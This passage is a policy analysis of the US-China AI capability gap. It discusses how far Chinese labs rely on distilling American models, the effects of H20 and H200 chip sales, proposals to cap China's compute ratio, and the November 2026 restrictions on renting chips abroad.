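Followers also learn which ideas work. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In both cases the followers had limited public information but knew the result was possible.

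The saving is limited because a lab that learns of a new method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could simply copy finished methods, they would have less need to experiment.

### Whether Chinese labs use their chips better

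Chinese labs might instead stay close because they get more out of each chip. For this to explain the whole 6.5 months, they would have to be about four times as efficient as American labs working at the same time.

Chinese labs have published important methods. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses what a model has to keep in memory about the text it is processing. Its group relative policy optimisation scores each answer against other answers to the same question, so developers don't need to train a second model to predict how good an answer will be. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese labs lead the world in research on making models more efficient. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

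Epoch gives several reasons to doubt that efficiency closes the gap. Testing a new method takes computing power, so labs with more chips can test more ideas. Some methods also save more computing power in larger training runs, which favours labs that can afford them. American labs probably have the best researchers too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still large after adjusting for the cost of living.

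The openness of Chinese labs also weakens this explanation. An efficient method narrows the capability gap only while the other side lacks it, and American labs can read DeepSeek's papers. Once both sides use the method, a sixteenfold gap in chips matters as much as it did before. OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret, so any lasting advantage from unpublished methods could easily belong to American labs.

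R1's low cost also doesn't clearly separate the two explanations, because DeepSeek did its own engineering but had already seen that o1 worked. Undisclosed chips would make this harder to judge, since a lab that uses more chips than outsiders know about looks more efficient than it is. US officials say DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and DeepSeek does not identify the chips in its report on V4. The company admits that it lacks the chips to offer the most capable version to most customers, so any savings from its methods have not ended the shortage.

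### A steady lag while the compute gap grows

If Chinese labs depend partly on American models, the lag is a poor measure of the compute gap. Suppose the ratio of computing power doubles from 16 to 32. With g = 13, the formula would then put China 16.2 months behind on computing power alone, instead of 13. If Chinese labs still made up half of that lag by distilling American models, the actual lag would rise from 6.5 months to 8.1. But if they distilled more and made up 60 per cent, it would stay at 6.5. An official who watched only the lag would miss that the controls had become more effective and Chinese labs more dependent on American models.

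Distillation may have grown in this way in 2026. Anthropic reported a total of 16 million exchanges in February and 180 million messages in September. However, the reports cover different periods and companies, and better detection could account for part of the rise.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's lag is evidence of copying because it has stayed at a few months since early 2025. On this view, Chinese labs release a model once they have distilled the latest American one, and labs working independently would not trail by such a regular interval. But under the formula, the lag stays steady even without copying if R and g are steady, and Epoch tentatively guesses that the capability gap has changed little because the compute gap has changed little. The gap in test scores was also less regular than the argument requires.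 By SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's index, it grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 that November.

### What happens if American labs slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the industry to slow down but thinks the American lead limits how far it can. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that do not slow "will pull ahead". This assumes that the speed of Chinese projects does not depend on the speed of American ones.

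Suppose American models improve by 14 index points a year and lead Chinese models by 7.6 points, or six and a half months. American labs then halve their pace to 7 points a year. If the Chinese pace doesn't depend on the American one, Chinese labs continue at 14 points a year and catch up in 13 months. If half of their pace depends on it, they slow to 10.5 points and catch up in 26 months. If all of it does, they slow to 7 points and never catch up. The 50% dependence is an invented figure, and the Institute for Progress estimate can't supply a real one because it concerns the size of the lag, not the Chinese pace.

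For this reason tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate homegrown Chinese capabilities, built with domestic chips, talent and data, from those that depend on US sources, such as distilled skills, smuggled chips and stolen secrets. If the United States slowed down, only the homegrown capabilities would keep advancing at full speed.

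In one of the two slowdowns ChinaTalk examined, American labs accept limits on their computing power or on using AI to automate their own research. ChinaTalk expects this would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. If the labs gave up half their chips, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall from 16 to 8, which by the formula would shorten the lead by about three months. A permanent ceiling would reduce the lead much more. If American computing power stayed constant while China's grew 2.5-fold each year, the two would be equal after three years.

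In the other, labs keep building models but wait longer to release each one. Suppose a Chinese lab normally matches an American model six and a half months after the American lab builds and releases it, and American labs start waiting six months before releasing their models.

| Case | Months from building to Chinese match | Months from release to Chinese match |
|---|---|---|
| No hold | 6.5 | 6.5 |
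| Six-month hold, Chinese lab independent | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Six-month hold, Chinese lab needs the released model | 12.5 | 6.5 |

ChinaTalk expects holds on US model releases to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it, because Chinese labs would have less to learn from. A lag calculated from release dates would not show this. If Chinese labs made progress independently of US releases, the calculated lag would nearly vanish even though the true lead had not changed. If they depended on US releases, the calculated lag would stay the same even though the true lead had almost doubled.

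Losing access to US models might not slow Chinese labs for long, even though they depend on those models now. Once one Chinese lab has absorbed a skill, others can distil it from that lab's model. Coding ability, which Chinese labs seem to have copied most, can help them develop the next model themselves. CNAS reports that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

Some influential people in China also want to depend less on American models. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites one report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House, and another that he thought ByteDance could keep closing the gap with Claude by copying it but would hardly surpass it that way.

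### What the new defences could reveal

Since the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder. ChinaTalk reports that both now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to catch attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of people trying to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. According to Hindustan Times, the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

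If the Institute for Progress is right and the defences hold, the lag should rise from about 6.5 months towards 13. It should rise much less if homegrown progress matters more. Finding out will take time, because a lag measured against the leader's past can't grow by more than one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress. If the defences took effect in October 2026, the lag could not reach 13 months before late April 2027. Labs can also keep releasing models trained on data they collected earlier, which could delay the rise further.

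If the lag did not rise, the result would be ambiguous, because the remaining data might be enough. Cutting 180 million messages by 90 per cent leaves 18 million, more than the total in Anthropic's February accusation. Cutting them by 99 per cent leaves 1.8 million, or roughly 17 to 45 billion tokens if the messages are as long as the earlier exchanges. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, though a newer frontier model would presumably require more. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data.

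A growing lag would also be ambiguous, because Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the same months. Comparing the lag in mathematics with the lag in coding could help separate the causes. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical skill from distillation better than its coding skill, because the visible answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while a customer who uses the model for coding still sees the code and each action the model takes. If the loss of distilled data is slowing Chinese labs, they should fall behind faster in mathematics than in coding. A chip shortage would be less likely to produce that difference.

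Comparing companies would be another test. If ByteDance has kept to its founder's ban, the new defences should barely affect it, but the rental rules should hurt it badly because it relies on data centres abroad. Both should hurt Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of exchanging over 151 million messages with Claude in three months. If Alibaba's models fell further behind while ByteDance's kept pace, distillation would be the more likely cause of the small capability gap.

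## Why chip sales raise market share and shrink the compute gap

When an American company sells an AI chip to a Chinese company, America's share of the Chinese market and China's computing power both rise. Someone who judges the US lead by market share will call the sale a success, and someone who judges it by the compute gap will call it a failure, even if they agree on all the facts.

Suppose that without chip sales to China, the United States would have 16 units of computing power and China would have 1, made by a Chinese company. If an American chip company with a fixed supply sells one unit to a Chinese customer instead of an American one, the United States has 15 units and China has 2. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls from 16 to 7.5, while the American share of China's chips rises from zero to half.

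The supply of chips may not be fixed. The company might make an extra chip for the Chinese customer, and the profit might pay for another that it sells at home.

| Invented case | United States | China | Ratio | American share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Sale from a fixed supply | 15 | 2 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Company makes an extra unit to sell | 16 | 2 | 8 | 50% |
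| Profit also pays for a unit sold at home | 17 | 2 | 8.5 | 50% |

Extra supply makes little difference, because nearly all of the fall in the ratio comes from doubling China's small stock. To keep the ratio at 16, the United States would have to gain 16 new units from the sale.

What the Chinese customer would have done without the American chip matters much more. If it would have bought a second Chinese-made unit, China ends up with two units either way. The ratio is then 8 with or without the sale, as long as the American company can make an extra unit, and the sale affects only whose chips China uses. The case for selling is strongest if American chips replace Chinese ones and weakest if they add to China's total.

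### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

The H200, which President Trump approved for sale that December, was a much larger concession, because one H200 does about as much arithmetic as six or seven H20s. Administration officials pointed out that Nvidia had already replaced the H200 with a newer generation, Blackwell. But the H200 was still better than the best Chinese chip at the time, Huawei's 910C. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) found that it had about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth.

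Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the terms the Commerce Department set in January 2026. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. A third party had to test the chips in the United States, and buyers had to screen their own customers. Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25 per cent tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, made the market-share argument, saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

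The condition on production capacity was meant to rule out sales from a fixed supply. In the invented example, ruling them out only raises the final ratio from 7.5 to 8. The limit on quantity matters more, but it was loose. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculated that it could allow sales of as many as two million chips, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that.

Far fewer chips reached China, as these figures show.

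| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for H200s, by April 2026 | More than 2 million |
| US approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 | Nearly 900,000, from Nvidia and AMD |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, autumn 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s that Beijing might allow in, reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s that several large internet companies received | About 10,000 each |

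A congressional committee provided the number of approvals, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The approvals included thousands of chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies with Chinese military backing. The committee also said that Alibaba and ByteDance had commented on the proposed licence conditions through Nvidia, though it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of their changes.

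The last three figures come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use their few H200s to train models and Chinese chips to run them. If so, Beijing was trying to get the computing power that Chinese labs needed most while keeping the larger and steadier market for Huawei.

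Nvidia's sales figures also suggest that few chips reached China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. These sales made up only 2.2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026).

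The chips in Hong Kong are hard to count under either measure. They count as American sales if customers have paid for them. But while they sit in storage, they don't add to China's usable computing power, tie any Chinese developer to Nvidia's software, or serve American customers.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. CNA reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

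### A limit on China's total computing power

Phillips-Robins and Tan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, take the administration's wish to sell as given and ask how it could do so without closing the compute gap. They propose limiting both the quality and the number of chips sold. A chip sold to China could be no better than the best one Chinese companies make in commercial quantities, so neither a Chinese prototype nor progress by Nvidia would raise the limit. The government would cap the number sold to keep American computing power at a chosen multiple of China's.

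They put the current multiple between 9 and 12 and suggest a target of 8 or 9. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule that would allow chip sales only while the United States has at least ten times China's data-centre compute.

If U is American compute, C is Chinese compute and r is the target ratio, the most that American companies could sell is

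S = U/r − C

Suppose the US has computing power equal to 16 million H100s and China has 1.6 million, a ratio of 10. If chipmakers produced extra chips for sale to China, a target ratio of 8 would allow sales of 400,000 H100-equivalents, a target of 9 would allow about 178,000, and Moolenaar's rule would allow none. The existing limit would let Chinese customers buy two million H200s if American customers bought four million, which would reduce the ratio from 10 to 5.6.

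The proposal resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, except that it applies to a country's whole stock of chips. For every eight units the United States adds at home, American companies could sell China one more. Every unit that Huawei makes would reduce American sales by one.

Mistakes about Chinese production would therefore matter a lot. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If the additional 600,000 were all 910Cs, they would be worth about 460,000 H100-equivalents, more than the entire allowance in the example. An official who left them out and permitted 400,000 in sales would think the ratio was 8 when it was 6.5. Moolenaar's threshold also falls inside the estimated range of 9 to 12, so two competent analysts could disagree about whether any sales were legal.

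Moolenaar suggests that intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial work and that an error would affect a whole year of orders. The effects would last even longer, because chips stay useful for years. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it imported before the 2023 limits. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest choosing a cautious ratio if selling too much is the greater danger, and a looser one if losing sales is.

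The limit might satisfy neither side. If Chinese customers bought the full 400,000, those chips would make up a fifth of China's stock, which may be too little to keep most Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. Beijing could also refuse the chips, as it did with most of the H200s.

### Whether withholding chips speeds up Chinese production

Jensen Huang and his allies argue that export controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. They say the controls force Chinese customers to buy worse chips, and that these customers' money and experience help Huawei improve. The argument persuaded President Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. China's self-sufficiency in AI chips more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. DeepSeek is adopting Huawei's chips and rewriting its software to run on them, according to Tom's Hardware's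 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

The historian Chris Miller considers a different counterfactual. He argues that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's AI chips, would have become a major producer if it had been able to buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it can't sell them to China, so SMIC has to use older ones.

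Production figures support both sides. By Epoch's estimates, Huawei will make nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, which suggests it has benefited from a protected market. But those chips still have less than 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's output, which suggests something is holding Huawei back.

Both arguments could be right, because they concern different controls. Chip controls raise demand for Chinese chips, and equipment controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can make.

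| | US sells chips to China | US withholds chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Equipment available** | Chinese chipmakers can expand but have to compete with Nvidia | Chinese chipmakers have the market to themselves and can expand to fill it |
| **Equipment withheld** | China depends on American chips, and its own makers stay small | Chinese chipmakers have the market to themselves but can't fill it |

Huang's warning is most plausible in the upper right of the table. Since October 2022 the United States has mostly been in the lower right, though both sets of controls have had gaps. Someone who cared only about market share might prefer the lower left, where the United States sells China chips but not the means to make them.

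Supply currently seems to limit sales of Chinese chips more than demand does. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese chips can't fill the gap immediately, and that AI companies compete with phone and car chipmakers for SMIC's limited capacity. The H200's unofficial price has tripled, which also suggests a shortage. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, an American chip sold today mostly adds to China's total instead of replacing a Chinese one.

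Over a longer period, sales in a protected market could still pay for new Chinese factories and better designs. Suppose Chinese companies make one unit of computing power this year. If American companies sell China two units a year, Chinese output grows 30 per cent a year, and if they sell nothing, it grows 60 per cent. After five years, China would have gained 19 units with American sales and 16 without them. After six years, it would have gained 25 with sales and 26 without, and withholding chips would start to look like a mistake. But if equipment controls held Chinese growth to 30 per cent in both cases, China would always have less computing power without the sales.

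These growth rates are invented to illustrate what each side would have to prove, and no one has established the real ones. Advocates of selling need evidence that the controls raised China's growth rate, since Huawei's output might have risen anyway.

Beijing's handling of the H200 weakens the protected-market argument. Washington allowed the sales and Beijing itself protected Huawei, so it might have done the same without American controls. A defender of the argument could reply that Chinese companies bought freely from Nvidia before 2022, and that Beijing learned from the controls not to depend on a supplier that could be cut off. Beijing wanted to lead in chips by 2030 long before the controls, but they may have made it more willing to accept shortages in the meantime.

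The controls also haven't made leading Chinese labs independent of American technology so far. McGuire told CFR in July 2026 that China was becoming more reliant on it to keep up. The White House had alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

### The rental restrictions of November 2026

Renting lets Chinese companies use American chips without importing them. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not explicitly mention remote access. The controls moved some of China's demand to its neighbours. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

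Nvidia counts a chip in Malaysia as a sale no matter who uses it. For the American government, renting has one advantage over selling because it can be stopped later. Miller's *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* mentions that some analysts saw Chinese dependence on rented chips as possible leverage.

Washington moved to restrict this access with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the rule would prevent companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipments.

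The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a legal measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to several data centres linked to work as one. At eight chips each, the 300 servers that Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia in 2025 would have been about three times the limit.

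According to Garcia Herrero, the Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips abroad make up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027. ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025 imply a higher share, about 37 per cent. If China lost access to the 23 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would rise by 30 per cent, which equals only a little over a month of progress by the earlier formula. The loss would be far more serious for a lab that trains its models mainly on rented chips.

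Moonshot is such a lab. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who said that the usual six months between its major releases could grow to 12 or more if it lost all access to chips abroad, and that chips in China could not make up the shortfall. The same person expected Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. The article also reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and has been looking for capacity in Europe.

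Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One source said the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters as the planned model. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size.

The rule probably did not cause the missed November release. It had been in force for less than two weeks by the end of that month, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. One of the people who described the delay partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, which were already in place. The longer delays are predictions by anonymous sources.

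Data centres in Asia also seem to have lost Chinese customers. Ronit Jain, who runs the New York startup Liquid Compute, says operators there have spare capacity and are trying to rent it to American buyers. His company's index for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent after the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. But The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that prices had already started to fall in October, before the rule, and that the chip had cost $4.55 an hour a year earlier. A small fall after such a large rise doesn't show much by itself, and Jain's company is building an exchange for computing capacity, so it stands to gain from attention to these prices.

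If American companies take over this capacity, the compute gap will widen because China will lose chips and the United States will gain them. The size of the change is uncertain. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand has Chinese links, or up to 63 per cent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. She suggests watching signs such as Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and American licences for Chinese tenants.

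### Separating the causes

Too much changed at once in November to isolate the effect of the rental restrictions. The same rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. It also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad, for example by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* describes this manufacturing restriction as a ban. Nvidia announced the end of its Hopper shipments in the same week. A later shortage in China could come from any of these changes.

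Kyle Chan told VOA that defences against distillation would probably first slow the smaller updates between major releases, because labs use other models' answers mainly in post-training, which refines an existing model. Limits on rented computing power would probably do more to delay flagship models, which need large pretraining runs to build their basic abilities. If Chinese labs kept publishing good updates but their flagships came late, chip limits would be a likelier cause than defences against distillation.

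Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expects the rental rule to affect some companies more than others. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to train on its chips. A delay at Moonshot but not DeepSeek would therefore be evidence that the rule works. However, defences against distillation have also slowed Moonshot, which makes a delay there harder to attribute to the rule. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy.

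Chinese companies may also find ways around the rule. They can still rent data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times. Washington could also loosen the rule before its effects are measurable, because the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on the talks before then.

Even a clear delay wouldn't settle the argument about Chinese self-sufficiency. Chan expects the restrictions to widen the capability gap in the near term but make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign controls later. He thinks the real benchmark will be how well Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

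### No agreed forecast from 2022

When the controls began in October 2022, nobody recorded an agreed forecast of the American lead with and without them. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts at the time put the lead at three years or more. A lag of about six months looks like a failure compared with that estimate, but the experts may have been measuring something else, since Epoch's index has shown no lag above 14 months since 2023.

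The choice of baseline can change whether the controls look like a success or a failure. If China would have caught up by 2026 without them, a six-month lag means the controls added six months to the US lead. If China would have been six months behind anyway, the controls added nothing. If it would have been a year behind, they shortened the US lead by six months, perhaps by pushing Chinese labs to use their chips more efficiently. Kennedy's 1963 warnings at least included numbers and dates for what might happen if policy failed.

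Some predictions about the rental rule's effects can be checked. Moonshot released its last three major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so Kimi K4 would normally be due around January 2027. The person familiar with the company expects it in mid-2027, which would make it about six months late, though defences against distillation may account for part of the delay.
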